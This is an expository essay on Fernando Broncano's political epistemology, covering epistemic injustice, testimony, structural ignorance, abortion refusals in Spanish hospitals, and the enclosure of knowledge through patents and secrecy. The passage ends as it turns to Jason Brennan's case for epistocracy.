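# Fernando Broncano on public ignorance, private knowledge and the expropriation of knowledge

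## The two books and their idea of knowledge

Fernando Broncano is a Spanish philosopher who argues that power shapes who can know what, and that damage to people's capacity to know is a form of injustice. He came to the subject from the philosophy of science and technology. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his chair at Universidad Carlos III in Madrid to 2004, and the Science Media Centre in Spain now lists him as professor emeritus of logic and philosophy of science. He completed a doctorate at Salamanca in 1981 and then studied under Ernest Sosa at Brown University, according to Carlos III's profile of him. Sosa's account of knowledge became the basis for Broncano's own.

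Lengua de Trapo published Broncano's *Puntos ciegos* ("Blind Spots") in 2019, with the subtitle "Public ignorance and private knowledge". The publisher presents it as a book about the balance between what members of a society must know together, in order to share meanings and plans, and what they must learn to ignore because knowing it would endanger the social order. Broncano asks which powers set that balance and whether anyone can change it.

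*Conocimiento expropiado* ("Expropriated Knowledge") followed in 2020, published by Akal. According to the blurb on Barnes & Noble's page, the book is about the least visible kind of injustice, which works through control over information and knowledge. Broncano wrote it both for readers who know some philosophy and for people who worry about the place of knowledge in society, though the latter will need patience. Zaragoza Bernal (2021) admires the book but compares its more than 400 pages to a forest where one might have hoped for a garden, and complains of repetitions and misprints that an editor should have caught.

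Broncano (2022) explains the book's structure more clearly in *Sinopsis de Conocimiento expropiado*, a summary he wrote for a journal symposium on the book. In the five chapters of part one, he defines the field, tells its history and chooses a concept of knowledge. Part two, "Epistemologies of resistance", takes its title from a book by the philosopher José Medina and covers the ways people suffer harm as knowers and fight back. Part three is about democracy, and knowledge as a good that a society must share out.

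### Where justice enters

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people get it and what it is worth. For a long time, philosophers in the analytic tradition, in which Broncano trained, pictured the knower as a single person with senses, memory and reason. Social epistemologists also study what people learn from what others tell them, what two equally well-informed people should do when they disagree, and how groups come to know things or become polarised. Much of this work raises no question of justice. For example, one can ask whether a large jury gets more verdicts right than a small one without asking whether anybody has been wronged.

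Political epistemology, as Broncano uses the term, studies how knowledge and the social order affect each other, with justice as a central concern. His most recent statement, *Conocimiento, democracia y riesgo epistémico* (Broncano, 2026), describes the field as having two sets of norms, one for a just social order and one for a good epistemic order. The epistemic norms impose duties on people who exchange knowledge. Sociologists and political scientists study how social standing and knowledge are in fact related, while philosophers ask how they ought to be related.

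His main hypothesis is that social positions and epistemic positions affect each other. A social position is where a person or group stands in society, which sets what they can do and choose. An epistemic position is how well placed they are to know something. Broncano Rodríguez (2024), in *¿Qué es lo político y lo epistémico de la epistemología política?*, an article for the Spanish journal *Logos*, includes in this a person's faculties, practical skills and intellectual character, the people around them who help them learn what they could not learn alone, and the texts, instruments, media and institutions within their reach. He prefers the word "position" to "perspective" because one position allows several perspectives, and because a position has inertia. People can quickly look at a question from another side, but changing how well placed they are to answer it usually takes much longer.

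Broncano gives two examples of how society affects what people know. A student wins a scholarship to Princeton and learns far more epistemology than she otherwise would have, while a man's membership of a xenophobic group prevents him from finding out what some migrants newly rescued near the Canary Islands are actually like. The ironworker Broncano describes in the *Logos* article illustrates the other direction, from knowledge to society. At the start of the nineteenth century, this man's mastery of his material, most of it tacit, earned him a respected place among his neighbours. Then factories filled with machine tools that embodied the same skill. This economic change made his knowledge useless, and he lost his standing as a result, ending as an unskilled attendant who kept pace with the machine.

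The hypothesis is hard to deny in this general form, since nobody doubts that schooling depends on money or that expertise brings respect. The synopsis adds a stronger claim, that social position usually worsens epistemic position and improves it only locally. This is an empirical generalisation, which Broncano supports with cases and other people's theories but not with measurements, and the scholarship student is a case that points the other way.

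### A belief as an attempt

Broncano needs a concept of knowledge to say exactly what is damaged. He approaches it through a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates asks whether knowledge is worth more than a belief that merely happens to be true. A traveller who guesses the road correctly arrives just as surely as one who knows the way. Some philosophers answer that knowledge comes from a reliable process, but Linda Zagzebski replies that good coffee is no better because a reliable machine made it. Likewise, if truth is all that matters, a true belief is no better because a reliable process produced it.

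Sosa's solution, which Broncano adopts, is to stop treating a belief as a product separable from its maker. Beliefs, Sosa writes, are "not maps but attempts". Someone who forms a belief is trying to get something right, and we can judge the attempt as we judge other performances, by asking whether it succeeded and whether the success was due to the person who made it.

Sosa's standard example is an archer. A beginner shuts her eyes, shoots and hits the bullseye. Her shot is accurate but shows no skill. Next, an expert aims carefully, but a gust blows the arrow off course and a second gust happens to blow it back, so it lands in the centre. This shot is both accurate and skilful, but the archer cannot take credit for the hit because it depended on the second gust. Sosa calls a shot "apt" only when it hits the target because of the archer's competence.

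The same holds for beliefs. Knowledge is apt belief, which means belief that is correct because of the believer's competence. Suppose someone with good eyesight glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She reads it properly and her belief about the time is true, but she does not know the time. As in the case of the two gusts, she is right by coincidence and not because of her competence.

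So far this is a theory about individuals, and Broncano admits in the synopsis that most virtue epistemology, the family of views to which Sosa's belongs, still centres on one person's intellectual abilities. In the *Logos* article he develops the theory by discussing luck. People protect themselves against internal luck, such as a careless guess, by training their own abilities. External luck is harder to exclude. A scientist who finds a vaccine may be brilliant, but her success would be a fluke without the laboratories, review systems and funding structure that catch errors she would miss. Her competence extends into institutions that other people built and maintain. If that is right, anyone who wrecks those institutions harms her as a knower, even though her brain is unaffected.

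The 2026 article contains another archer, William Tell, who must shoot an apple off his son's head. Tell checks the wind, the distance and the steadiness of his hand far more strictly than he would at a fair. Broncano argues that the standard for knowing rises because of what Tell's belief will do to someone who depends on him, not because of private interests. He also holds that most beliefs have people who depend on them in some way.

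### From damage to injustice

Broncano's theory rests on the inference that if knowing is something agents do, then damaging a person's knowing damages that person's agency, the capacity to act and to answer for the result. He combines this with a view of justice as the distribution of capacities to decide the course of one's own life. One of those capacities is deciding for oneself what to believe about the world, so a society that weakens it in some of its members takes from them part of what justice is supposed to protect.

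For Broncano, giving people the facts they lack is not enough to remedy unfair ignorance. A person who receives correct answers but is not allowed to ask questions, check what she is told or be believed gains true beliefs without gaining any agency. If knowledge were only a stock of true information, ignorance could still be unfair, but only as a lack of facts, and supplying them would correct it.

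Harms to epistemic agency have many causes, Broncano writes in the synopsis, and they raise questions of justice when they track the social position of the people who suffer them. A blow to the head, by contrast, can ruin someone's memory without anyone having wronged them. On this basis, he defines epistemic injustice as the degrading of an agent's epistemic position and authority because social position interferes. In each case, he therefore has to show that social position caused the harm, not just that the two are correlated.

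Broncano insists that knowledge is an objective fact in the world, and in the same passage of the book he makes it depend on the agent's situation and perspective. In *La epistemología como epistemología política* (2022), Josep Corbí, a philosopher at the University of Valencia, doubts that Broncano is entitled to both claims. Corbí grants that the aim of combining them is clear but finds no concepts in the book that would achieve it. The archer example is of limited help here, because everyone on the field can see where the arrow landed. When people in unequal positions disagree about what happened between them, they often disagree about what would count as getting it right.

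### What "political" means

Broncano holds that modern epistemology had a political side from the start. He calls the theories of knowledge that arose in Baroque Europe "epistemologies of defeat". As Zaragoza Bernal explains the argument, the defeat was that of Renaissance humanism, whose hopes of freedom were destroyed by the bloodshed of the Wars of Religion. Philosophers then looked for guarantees. Hobbes offered security through a political pact and Descartes offered certainty through method, which Broncano sees as two halves of a single promise. In the synopsis he extends the account to Spinoza and the Enlightenment, and reads all of them as reflecting on what knowledge is worth to people and societies under regimes of intolerance.

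This is suggestive as history, and Zaragoza Bernal points out a precedent in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's study of Hobbes and Robert Boyle. But the history proves less about the present, because a field can move beyond the problems it began with, as probability theory moved beyond gambling.

The history matters more for Corbí's complaint about the word "political". He finds Broncano using "political epistemology" in three senses. In some passages it means a new discipline on the border between epistemology and political philosophy. In others it means a way of doing epistemology that centres on the role of knowledge in social and political life. Elsewhere Broncano seems to think that all epistemology is political by nature, even when its practitioners deny it. For instance, he remarks that when the followers of John Rawls and public choice theorists dropped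 knowledge from political philosophy, the omission "was already a form of political epistemology".

A philosopher who studies perception and never thinks about power is working in a neighbouring field if political epistemology is a discipline, but has misunderstood her own subject if all epistemology is political. Corbí thinks the senses fit together for anyone who agrees with Broncano that two questions are fundamental. They ask what place knowledge has in the making of persons and in the making of societies. But a philosopher may well refuse to treat those questions as central, and would need an argument to be persuaded. Corbí reads the book's long historical chapters as an attempt to provide one.

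Broncano (2022) answers in the same symposium, in *Respuestas a los comentarios*, using a case that another contributor, Rosana Triviño, supplied. A woman asks for an abortion in a public health system, and the staff refuse on grounds of conscience. She depends on their technical skill. Dependence is not wrong in itself, and social life would stop without it. Broncano calls the relation one of authority when both sides recognise the dependence as legitimate and each recognises the other as an agent. Here the staff can give her no reason except their own moral view, so the relation becomes one of mere power. They also disregard what she knows about her body and her circumstances, so he counts the case as epistemic as well as political. On this account, the political begins where authority comes into play and people can ask whether it is more than power.

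He says only that this "perhaps" clears up some of the ambiguity, and his caution is justified, because he now has a test for when a relation between knowers is political, but whether epistemology as a whole is political remains open. The woman who misreads the stopped clock has an epistemic problem, yet no one in the story holds authority over anyone. Broncano could say that she learned to tell the time from other people, since he finds traces of testimony, knowledge passed on by telling, in every exercise of knowing. But this shows only that politics could enter anywhere, not that it is always there.

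In his 2024 *Logos* article, Broncano takes the more modest course. He imagines a sceptic who says that whatever is political in political epistemology is not epistemology. In response, he sets out to show when questions of justice raise questions of knowledge, and vice versa. He now writes that the field deals with the epistemic capacities people use to legitimate or criticise a political order. He also states both directions of his original hypothesis more sharply. Epistemic positions help to make social positions legitimate or illegitimate, and social positions can degrade epistemic ones. His example of legitimacy is parents' authority over a child, which disappears if they cannot meet the child's need for care. Meeting that need takes knowledge and skill as well as feeling.

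The new wording draws on the American philosopher Charles Larmore, who argues that reasonable people will always disagree about what justice is, so political philosophy has to start from the need for rules that people can accept as authoritative. Broncano follows him, though he still speaks of justice throughout the article. To call a harm to someone's knowing a political wrong, he therefore has to show that the person depended on others for knowledge, or for a hearing, and that those others held their position by power alone. He no longer needs everyone to share one theory of justice.

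## How social position damages knowledge

People depend on one another for knowledge mainly through testimony, which Broncano treats as the basis of all shared knowledge. Teachers, researchers, judges and journalists could not work without it. In his replies to critics, Broncano adds that people also learn about one another's lives through testimony, including the harm that violence and discrimination do.

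Broncano models testimony on what happens in court. Before a witness says what she saw, she tacitly gives her word and makes herself answerable for what she says. The person who asked for her testimony then has a duty to accept it. This duty can hardly be absolute, since courts also cross-examine witnesses, and Broncano agrees that the circumstances of each case settle who is responsible for what. Still, on this view, ignoring a thermometer is at worst a mistake, but refusing to take a speaker's word without good reason wrongs her.

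Broncano calls testimony a social institution with its own conditions and norms, in a passage Carmen Martínez-Sáez quotes in the 2022 symposium on his book in the journal Quaderns de Filosofia. The people involved need a suitable aim, the competence to reach it and attitudes that fit the task. The institution can be as small as the answer to a casual question or as large as a society's effort to remember a period of cruelty. Broncano compares the whole network of testimony to pollination, an image he takes from the economist Yann Moulier Boutang. Countless small exchanges sustain knowledge, so damage to the network also harms people who took no part in the exchange that went wrong.

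### Two injustices and a wider definition

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 for a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower", a definition Zaragoza Bernal quotes. In testimonial injustice, one of the two forms she described, a hearer gives a speaker less credit than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. In Fricker's example, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her partner, Dickie Greenleaf, but Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

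In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts they need to understand or explain their own experience, because their group has had no part in making them. Carmita Wood was an administrative worker in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University in the mid-1970s. A distinguished professor kept touching her, and one night he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She began to use the stairs and developed chronic pain in her back and neck. When she asked for a transfer and did not get one, she resigned. An official at the unemployment office asked why, and all she could say was "personal reasons", because the term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist.

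Broncano's wider definition starts from harm. In the synopsis, he follows the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought we understand justice best by looking at injustices first, and the Spanish philosopher Carlos Thiebaut, who makes harm the central concept of moral theory. Broncano's definition requires that social position cause the harm. It covers both of Fricker's cases and many with no prejudiced hearer. If a girl's parents and teachers never thought a subject worth teaching her, someone who doubts what she says about it years later may be right, but she has still suffered an injustice.

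In the book, Broncano objects that Fricker limits testimony to what passes between a speaker and a hearer, and leaves out whether their community has a climate of trust in which people take care to share what they know. He also counts more people among the victims. Kant held that a lie does harm beyond the situation in which someone tells it, and Broncano, drawing on the philosopher Saray Ayala, argues that discriminatory speech likewise helps sustain discrimination. José Luis Moreno Pestaña, a philosopher who discussed the book for the newspaper *El Salto*, sees two reasons here to care about how a society distributes knowledge: lies corrupt self-respect, and people have obligations to one another.

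The wider definition makes it harder to assign blame. Fricker can blame Mr Greenleaf, but there may be nobody to blame when someone's poor epistemic position results from decades of schooling and custom.

### Harm to everyone's knowledge

According to Broncano, epistemic injustice harms a whole community in its social imaginary, its shared epistemic resources and the design of its institutions.

A social imaginary is the shared picture people have of how their society works and who does what in it. In the Quaderns de Filosofia symposium, Medina uses the association between Black people and crime in the United States to show how a social imaginary can do damage. The association exposes Black citizens to police abuse and imprisonment, and makes others less likely to believe or even understand them when they describe what happened.

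Common epistemic resources include the words and concepts available to everyone. The anthropologist Rita Segato, whom Medina cites, found that the murders of women in Ciudad Juárez looked senseless at first, which made them hard to fight. Activists then promoted the concept of feminicide, the killing of a woman because of her gender. But a new word does not help much if powerful people refuse to learn it. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus calls this refusal wilful hermeneutical ignorance. Medina thinks that legal systems are especially slow to take up concepts that come from protest movements.

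Institutions do harm through their rules and procedures. If a prison gives inmates no effective way to report on their own health, the inmates suffer first, but the public also loses the chance to learn what happens inside. Medina treats all three as harms to the agency of oppressed groups. Broncano puts more weight on the collective loss and holds that dominant groups' own view of society is damaged too.

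Their distorted view is part of what he calls structural ignorance, which is ignorance that institutions or culture produce and maintain, rather than just a gap in one person's knowledge. Medina adds that members of dominant groups are often ignorant of their own ignorance. For example, a manager who never hears from the cleaners might take their silence as proof that they have no complaints. Telling him to find out more will not help, because he doesn't think there is anything to learn.

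According to a passage that Zaragoza Bernal quotes from the book, such gaps have a function, since they help reproduce the existing society and its forms of domination. They plausibly have this effect, but that does not explain why they exist. Many things help preserve a social order without existing for that purpose, so Broncano needs to say in each case who or what maintains the ignorance.

### Abortion in public hospitals

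Triviño offers such an explanation for the abortion refusals that Broncano discusses in his replies. In many Spanish public hospitals, whole gynaecology departments object on grounds of conscience. When she wrote, public hospitals performed only 15 per cent of Spain's abortions, and none in five regions, including Madrid. One patient, Marta Vigara, was carrying a foetus with a severe malformation. The gynaecologists at the Hospital Clínico San Carlos in Madrid had been self-declared objectors since 2009 and would not end a pregnancy after detecting a heartbeat, so she had to go to a private clinic. Triviño adds that the gynaecologists did not tell her about the possible risk to her own health.

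Legislators placed abortion under medical control to protect women from unskilled practitioners. This gave doctors control over both the expert knowledge and access to the procedure, so a woman whose doctors refuse may lose a source of information as well as the treatment.

A woman may also lose credibility. Triviño cites reports of staff who questioned women's decisions, moralised or showed contempt. She regards compulsory information sessions and waiting periods as a subtler way of denying that a woman knows what is best for her own life.

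Other people's silence keeps these experiences hidden. Some junior doctors go along with their superiors' objection because they fear for their jobs. Health authorities pay private clinics to do the work and do nothing more about it. As a result, "everyone knows" that a certain hospital performs no abortions, but few people know when this began, why, or what happened to the women who asked for one. The arrangement also perpetuates itself, because gynaecologists can hardly learn the techniques in teaching hospitals that do not use them.

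Broncano calls this expropriation because it removes what the woman knows from the relation between patient and doctor. The word is strong, since she still knows what she knew before and nobody else has acquired it, but she has lost the power to have it taken into account in the decision.

However, a doctor may believe everything a patient says and still refuse treatment out of sincere moral conviction. The patient then loses access to treatment without losing credibility. Triviño accepts that conscientious objection protects the moral integrity of individuals, but she objects to whole departments refusing while they hold a monopoly. The epistemic part of her charge therefore depends on the contempt and the silence. Her evidence of contempt comes partly from press reports, and she calls her explanation of why institutions stay silent a hypothesis.

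### Does oppression give clearer sight?

Standpoint theorists hold that people who suffer discrimination are better placed to see where social injustice comes from, even if a low social position usually damages knowledge. Broncano takes this idea from the feminist Nancy Hartsock, who developed it from the Marxism of György Lukács. In *The political foundations of knowledge (II) Lukács revisited*, Moreno Pestaña explains part of its appeal by citing the philosopher Manuel Sacristán, who wondered why no great thinker remembers the job of sweeping up. Someone who starts from housework will ask questions about society that others miss.

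Broncano sympathises with the theory but denies that oppression and lucidity necessarily go together. Hermeneutical injustice can deprive people of the concepts they need to understand their situation. In *Fraternidad/sororidad y hegemonía* (2021), he adds that most people belong to several groups at once. A woman may face discrimination at work and oppression at home while holding power over her Latin American employees. He argues that such conflicting positions can make it harder for people to understand their own social position. Moreno Pestaña agrees that people have to work on their own position and gain some distance from it. He thinks judging ideas by the social experience of the person proposing them recalls the Stalinist division between bourgeois and proletarian science.

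Ayala accepts this too, but she worries about what it implies for the many married women in her home town, her mother among them, who do not see their situation as unjust. If political agency requires knowing that one's situation is unjust, then ignoring these women does not silence them as political agents. She draws a comparison with the 1931 debate in the Spanish parliament about votes for women. Victoria Kent wanted to educate women before they voted, while Clara Campoamor argued that a democratic republic could not deny them the vote in any case. Ayala sides with Campoamor. Her mother complains constantly about the cooking and about people who walk on the floor she has just mopped, and Ayala regards these complaints as resistance even though her mother never speaks of injustice.

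Broncano agrees, and likens such complaints to the "weapons of the weak" that James C. Scott described among peasants in South-East Asia. He does not answer Ayala's other question, whether a society should first remedy ignorance or recognise political agency. Ayala also reports Corbí's suggestion that complaining may only relieve frustration and change nothing. If so, Broncano still needs a way to distinguish complaints that are acts of resistance from those that only bring relief.

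### Judging what people say

Martínez-Sáez finds a conflict between the book's description of testimony as a cooperative institution and its definition of testifying as telling an audience something in order to inform them of it. Letting slip something useful does not count. By this definition, Carmita Wood could not have testified to sexual harassment, because she did not yet have the concept.

Yet Wood did tell her story, at a seminar on women and work that Lin Farley ran at Cornell. Every woman there had had a similar experience, and none of them had ever told anyone. By talking, they recognised what their experiences had in common and saw the need for a name. The seminar is also a problem for Broncano's definition of epistemic dependence, in which one person learns from another who already knows, because everyone there learned something that nobody had known at the start. Martínez-Sáez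 argues that Wood was asking for a response as well as giving information, and that the idea of a cooperative institution explains this better. Martínez-Sáez would keep the narrower definition for cases like Marge's, in which the speaker knows exactly what she wants to say.

Broncano concedes that his presentation was inadequate here. He now says that a person can testify without the concepts if her audience listens actively and so completes the act. This is a good answer, though Wood had plenty of ordinary information to give about the lift, the stairs and the pain, all of which the narrow definition covers. The narrow definition leaves out the step from separate stories to a common pattern. The women took that step together, so the credit belongs to the group, and a theory that treats knowledge as a success due to the knower's competence has to allow that a group can be a knower.

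Jesús Navarro, a philosopher at the University of Seville, points out that a hearer's low estimate of what members of a disadvantaged group know about a subject may be accurate, because society denied them the chance to learn. Fricker cannot explain what is wrong in such a case, since the estimate fits the evidence. Broncano explains it by tracing the disadvantage to unjust structures. But his explanation gives the hearer no reason to believe the speaker any more than before, so the hearer can deplore the injustice, promise to support reform and still discount what the speaker says.

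Navarro therefore argues that it is unjust to judge people's reliability by their identity, even when the judgement is accurate for the group. Marge is a woman, but she is also a sensible person and a close friend of the people involved. How reliable she seems depends on which of these descriptions the hearer chooses, and Mr Greenleaf chooses the one that counts most against her. Navarro compares this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to connect the particular defendant to the crime and may not argue from the crime rate in the defendant's neighbourhood.

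In his reply, Broncano reads Navarro as warning mainly against raising people's credibility because of their identity, though this is only part of Navarro's point. He agrees that hearers must judge each speaker in her own circumstances, but suspects that Navarro makes a witness's credibility depend too much on her past record. For Broncano, giving one's word and accepting it are personal acts. In his view, Mr Greenleaf wrongs Marge as a person and, through her, all women.

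The two views are more compatible than this exchange suggests. Navarro wants hearers to set identity aside when a fairer comparison is available, but that is little help to a hearer who knows nothing else about the speaker. The duty to take a person at her word helps in that case, because it gives the hearer a reason to listen that does not depend on statistics about her group.

### Many viewpoints and one set of facts

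Corbí's doubt about objectivity becomes more pressing as victims' testimony carries more weight. Someone has to decide between conflicting viewpoints, and Broncano denies that there is a neutral position from which to do so. Corbí argues that letting many voices speak in a democracy is not enough, because they may only clash. Broncano should explain when a conversation between opposed voices can lead both sides to recognise something as a fact.

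Corbí himself, following the philosopher Bernard Williams, proposes that stories are more basic than knowledge. People make sense of events by telling a story about them, and a scientific explanation is one kind of story. He doesn't think every story is equally acceptable, and he borrows Isaiah Berlin's distinction between relativism and pluralism to explain why. A relativist says that you like coffee and I like champagne, and there is no more to discuss. A pluralist accepts that people pursue different ends but expects reasons that others can recognise as reasons. For example, feeling ill after breakfast is not a recognisable reason for supporting the death penalty.

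Broncano replies by citing a debate between the novelist J. M. Coetzee and the psychotherapist Arabella Kurtz. Kurtz held that people can overcome the confusion that trauma leaves by finding a story for it, and Coetzee objected that every story raises the question of whether it is true. Broncano thinks a broader idea of a story can resolve the tension, since people can live through a story together as well as tell it. For example, laboratory researchers may disagree about what they see in a Petri dish and still end up with a common account of their discovery.

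He wonders whether the example trivialises social conflict, and it does leave out the hardest part of such conflict. The researchers are looking at the same dish, accept many of the same methods, and all want a result. Prisoners and their guards may share none of these advantages, partly because of the injustices Broncano describes.

### Regaining the capacity to know

Medina thinks Broncano has diagnosed the damage well but needs to say more about how people repair it. His example is a jail in Durham, North Carolina, where staff systematically ignored individual complaints. The rules did not allow group complaints, but inmates set up the First Five Grieving Committee to make them anyway. Activists outside have helped by publishing inmates' letters or reading them aloud at public hearings on prisons.

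Broncano admits that his book did not treat activism properly. It says too little about how people lose their capacity as knowers, and even less about how they regain it. He has since distinguished two ways of resisting. In epistemic fraternity or sorority, people who have suffered the same thing exchange stories, and their common experience makes up for missing concepts. In solidarity, people support a struggle against something they have not suffered themselves, so their understanding of it remains partial. He gives Rosa Parks as an example of fraternity or sorority, and the staff of pro-choice clinics as an example of solidarity.

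The distinction helps explain who can contribute what, but Broncano acknowledges that the links between social activism and gains in knowledge need much more study. The Durham jail shows one difficulty. According to Medina, the inmates gained some power to make themselves heard as a group, but not as individuals.

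## How shared knowledge becomes private, and what democracy can do

In *Puntos ciegos*, Broncano argues that every society has to balance knowledge against ignorance, which raises the question of who sets the balance. The book's publisher describes its cases as conflicts in a battle against the *vallado*, or enclosure, of knowledge. The word refers to the kind of fence that landowners put around common land.

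The publisher lists the wide range of cases Broncano counts as enclosure, but not his arguments about them. Some involve deception, such as lies about the number of people killed in the Iraq war and Donald Trump's use of "post-truth" in his election campaign. Others involve leaked secrets. Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, passed military and diplomatic files to Julian Assange's WikiLeaks, Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence, and the Panama Papers revealed who owned thousands of offshore companies. The list also includes the big drug companies' patents, which close off knowledge by making it property.

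Each kind of fence has a different effect. A deceived person does not look for the truth because she thinks she already has it, whereas people often know that a secret exists and can demand to see it. Patents cause hardly any ignorance in the ordinary sense, since the applicant has to publish the invention. Anyone may read how to make a patented drug, but the law forbids them to make it. Broncano can still call patents enclosure because he counts practical knowledge as knowledge. In a passage that Corbí quotes from the 2020 book, Broncano defines knowledge as the expression of people's capacities to get information right and to bring about the results they intend.

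If every society needs some ignorance, as the thesis holds, then even people who oppose restrictions on knowledge must accept that some are justified. Voters cast secret ballots, for example, and examiners mark papers without seeing the names. Broncano accepts this in his 2026 article, where he writes that ignorance is not an unqualified evil. But we cannot decide which restrictions to keep by asking what the social order needs, because an unjust order also depends on people not finding things out.

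### One finding, four kinds of good

In *Conocimiento expropiado*, Broncano asks what kind of economic good knowledge is. His synopsis lists four kinds: private goods, club goods with limited access, common goods to which a community controls access, and public goods. He thinks knowledge can be any of these, depending on the situation.

Suppose a nurse on a dialysis ward notices that patients have fewer cramps if they take a certain drug in the evening. While only she knows this, the finding is a private good. She tells her colleagues, and the hospital adds the evening dose to a handbook for clinics that pay a subscription, which makes the finding a club good. Then the clinics and a patients' association set up a register of results and agree on rules for it. Anyone who contributes data may use the register, so the finding is now a common good. When they publish everything, it becomes a public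 good that any doctor can use without asking.

The finding itself stayed the same as the evidence for it grew, but who could exclude others from it changed. Economists usually also ask whether one person's use leaves less for the next. A fishing ground needs rules because every catch leaves fewer fish, but a thousand doctors can prescribe the evening dose without using up the nurse's discovery. The danger to a knowledge commons is instead that people may take from it and stop contributing.

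Broncano seems to have had contributions in mind when he spoke about commons at an event held by Economistas sin Fronteras. Vierheilig (2024), in *Sobre la conferencia de Fernando Broncano, "Políticas de conocimiento políticas de ignorancia"*, recalls the idea that a community might let people enjoy a common good such as nature only if they help to protect it. Vierheilig found this frightening, but wondered why people who keep destroying nature should be free to enjoy it. The rule would be harsh if applied to the dialysis register, since the sickest patients may be the least able to contribute.

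A society also has to decide whether knowledge must be shared out. Moreno Pestaña explains that Broncano starts from John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which citizens need whatever else they want from life. Broncano then corrects Rawls with Michael Walzer's view that a society settles what counts as such a good through its historical conflicts. On this basis, citizens can claim knowledge as a right. Moreno Pestaña uses an example from the philosopher Axel Honneth, in which people can claim social resources that match what they contribute, but nobody has a right to be loved in return. Knowledge seems to be more like the resources than like love. This leaves open who has the duty to provide knowledge, and how much.

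### Pollination and ownership

Broncano thinks private owners often take what is not theirs, because people produce knowledge together. He supports this with Moulier Boutang's image of pollination. Bees make honey, which a beekeeper can sell, but they also pollinate the neighbours' orchards. Economists call such unpaid benefits positive externalities. Guinand (2024), in *Políticas de conocimiento, políticas de ignorancia por Fernando Broncano*, a report of the same talk, contrasts pollination with a pyramid, in which a few people at the top create knowledge and pass it down. In Guinand's account, capitalism appropriates the benefits, leaves society with the costs, and breaks up the network through which knowledge spreads. The examples are patents and the division of university teaching into credits that not everyone can afford.

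The image fits the dialysis case well. The nurse learned to observe from her teachers, the patients described their cramps to her, and someone had developed the drug long before. If a company had bought the register before it became public, run one trial and patented the evening dose, it would have owned the result after making only the last of many contributions to it.

However, the fact that many people helped produce knowledge is not enough to show that keeping it private is expropriation. A baker also depends on farmers, road builders and the people who invented ovens, yet few would say that she expropriates her loaves. A loaf differs from a finding because only one person can eat it, while any number of people can use the same finding. Broncano's argument is therefore strongest when he combines the claim that many people made the knowledge with the fact that sharing it does not use it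 up.

Pollination also makes it hard to say who should get what, because nobody can work out each person's share in a finding that results from countless small acts. That is a reason to open the finding to everyone or to tax the profits, but not to give every contributor a property right. Guinand reports that Broncano's remedies include collective projects such as Wikipedia, and even the piracy of books, which make private knowledge accessible again. Piracy differs from Wikipedia in that it gives away an author's work without permission, whereas Wikipedia's editors give away their own.

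### What does expropriation take?

Broncano uses "expropriation" for two things. One is the private capture of common resources, as when the company patents the evening dose. The other is damage to the network of testimony, which people suffer when others discredit or silence them, as in the abortion refusals. In the synopsis, he explains the book's title through this damage and adds that it threatens the reproduction of society as a whole.

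To connect the two, Broncano draws on the American philosopher Kristie Dotson's concept of epistemic oppression, the persistent exclusion of people from contributing to knowledge, and on José Medina's analysis of arrogance and indolence as vices of the powerful. Someone who is sure he knows everything, or who sees no need to find out, does not take other people's knowledge into account. This explains why shared resources become poorer. But expropriation usually means that someone gains what is taken, and the arrogant listener gains nothing. "Exclusion" or "silencing" would be a clearer term here, with "expropriation" reserved for cases where somebody gains control.

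When the company patents the evening dose, the loss is not obvious, because the nurse still knows about it. But patients may lose access to the treatment if they cannot pay the new price. The nurse and the register's members lose control over who may use their finding and on what terms. They may also lose part of their agency, which Broncano considers the most important loss, if the clinics have to stop adjusting the treatment and learning from the results.

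Some patients never had access to the treatment, so the patent takes away nothing they had. Broncano can call their exclusion expropriation only if he assumes they had a claim to the finding from the start. His idea of knowledge as a primary good could justify that claim, but the argument would then rest on a theory of fair distribution, and the word "expropriated" would add only emphasis.

Vierheilig points out that mechanics know things most graduates do not, and indigenous peoples know a great deal that city dwellers have forgotten, yet both often rank low in society. Outsiders also steal indigenous knowledge for profit. Vierheilig concludes that social position depends on being able to profit from knowledge and make it look incomprehensible to outsiders. This is a fair correction to any simple version of Broncano's hypothesis, but it also supports his concern with control, because these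 people have knowledge but lack power over it.

### Patents, secrets and the word "unjustified"

A defender of patents can reply that without them there would often be nothing to share. Testing a drug costs much more than copying it, so a company that expects competitors to copy its product has little reason to pay for the trials. A patent offers the company a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. In the dialysis case, the nurse may have noticed a real effect or a chance run of good nights, and the company's trial could show which. If no one else will pay for that trial, the patent adds to public knowledge even though it restricts how that knowledge can be used.

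Secrecy can also prevent harm. Hospitals should not publish patients' records, and a court may need to hide the address of a threatened witness. Some files in a large leak may endanger people who did nothing wrong. Such secrecy can even protect testimony, because patients and witnesses will say less if they expect everyone to hear it.

Broncano's definition leaves room for such cases. He speaks of expropriation only when something damages access to the resources that agency requires "de forma injustificada" (without justification). This qualification makes the theory more plausible, but it doesn't provide a criterion for deciding which exclusions are justified. A drug company and its critics can agree that unjustified exclusion is wrong and still disagree about whether any given patent is justified.

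A better candidate for a test is the distinction between authority and power that Broncano drew when he discussed the abortion refusals. Dependence is legitimate when both sides can accept it and each recognises the other as an agent. Patients could accept depending on the company that holds the patent on the evening dose if the patent expires after a fixed time, a public body can limit the price, and the company has to disclose its trial results. If the company may charge what it likes and hide the results, it merely has power over them. The same test works for state secrets. Citizens cannot approve a particular secret without learning it, but they can approve rules about what officials may hide and for how long, and give an independent court the right to check.

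This offers a partial criterion, but it cannot settle how long a patent should last. That depends on the empirical question of how many discoveries companies would abandon if patents were shorter, and the patients who would benefit from those discoveries may not be ill yet. Acceptance is also a doubtful guide when one side controls what the other knows. People may accept a restriction on knowledge because they don't know what it keeps from them, and Broncano's account of structural ignorance implies that this will happen often.

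### Should those who know more rule?

Defenders of epistocracy argue that because voters know so little, people who know more should have more power. The best-known defender, the American philosopher Jason Brennan, compares the electorate to a jury in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that jurors who ignore the evidence wrong the defendant, and that careless or biased voters likewise wrong everyone who lives under the government they choose. He therefore considers schemes such as giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge.

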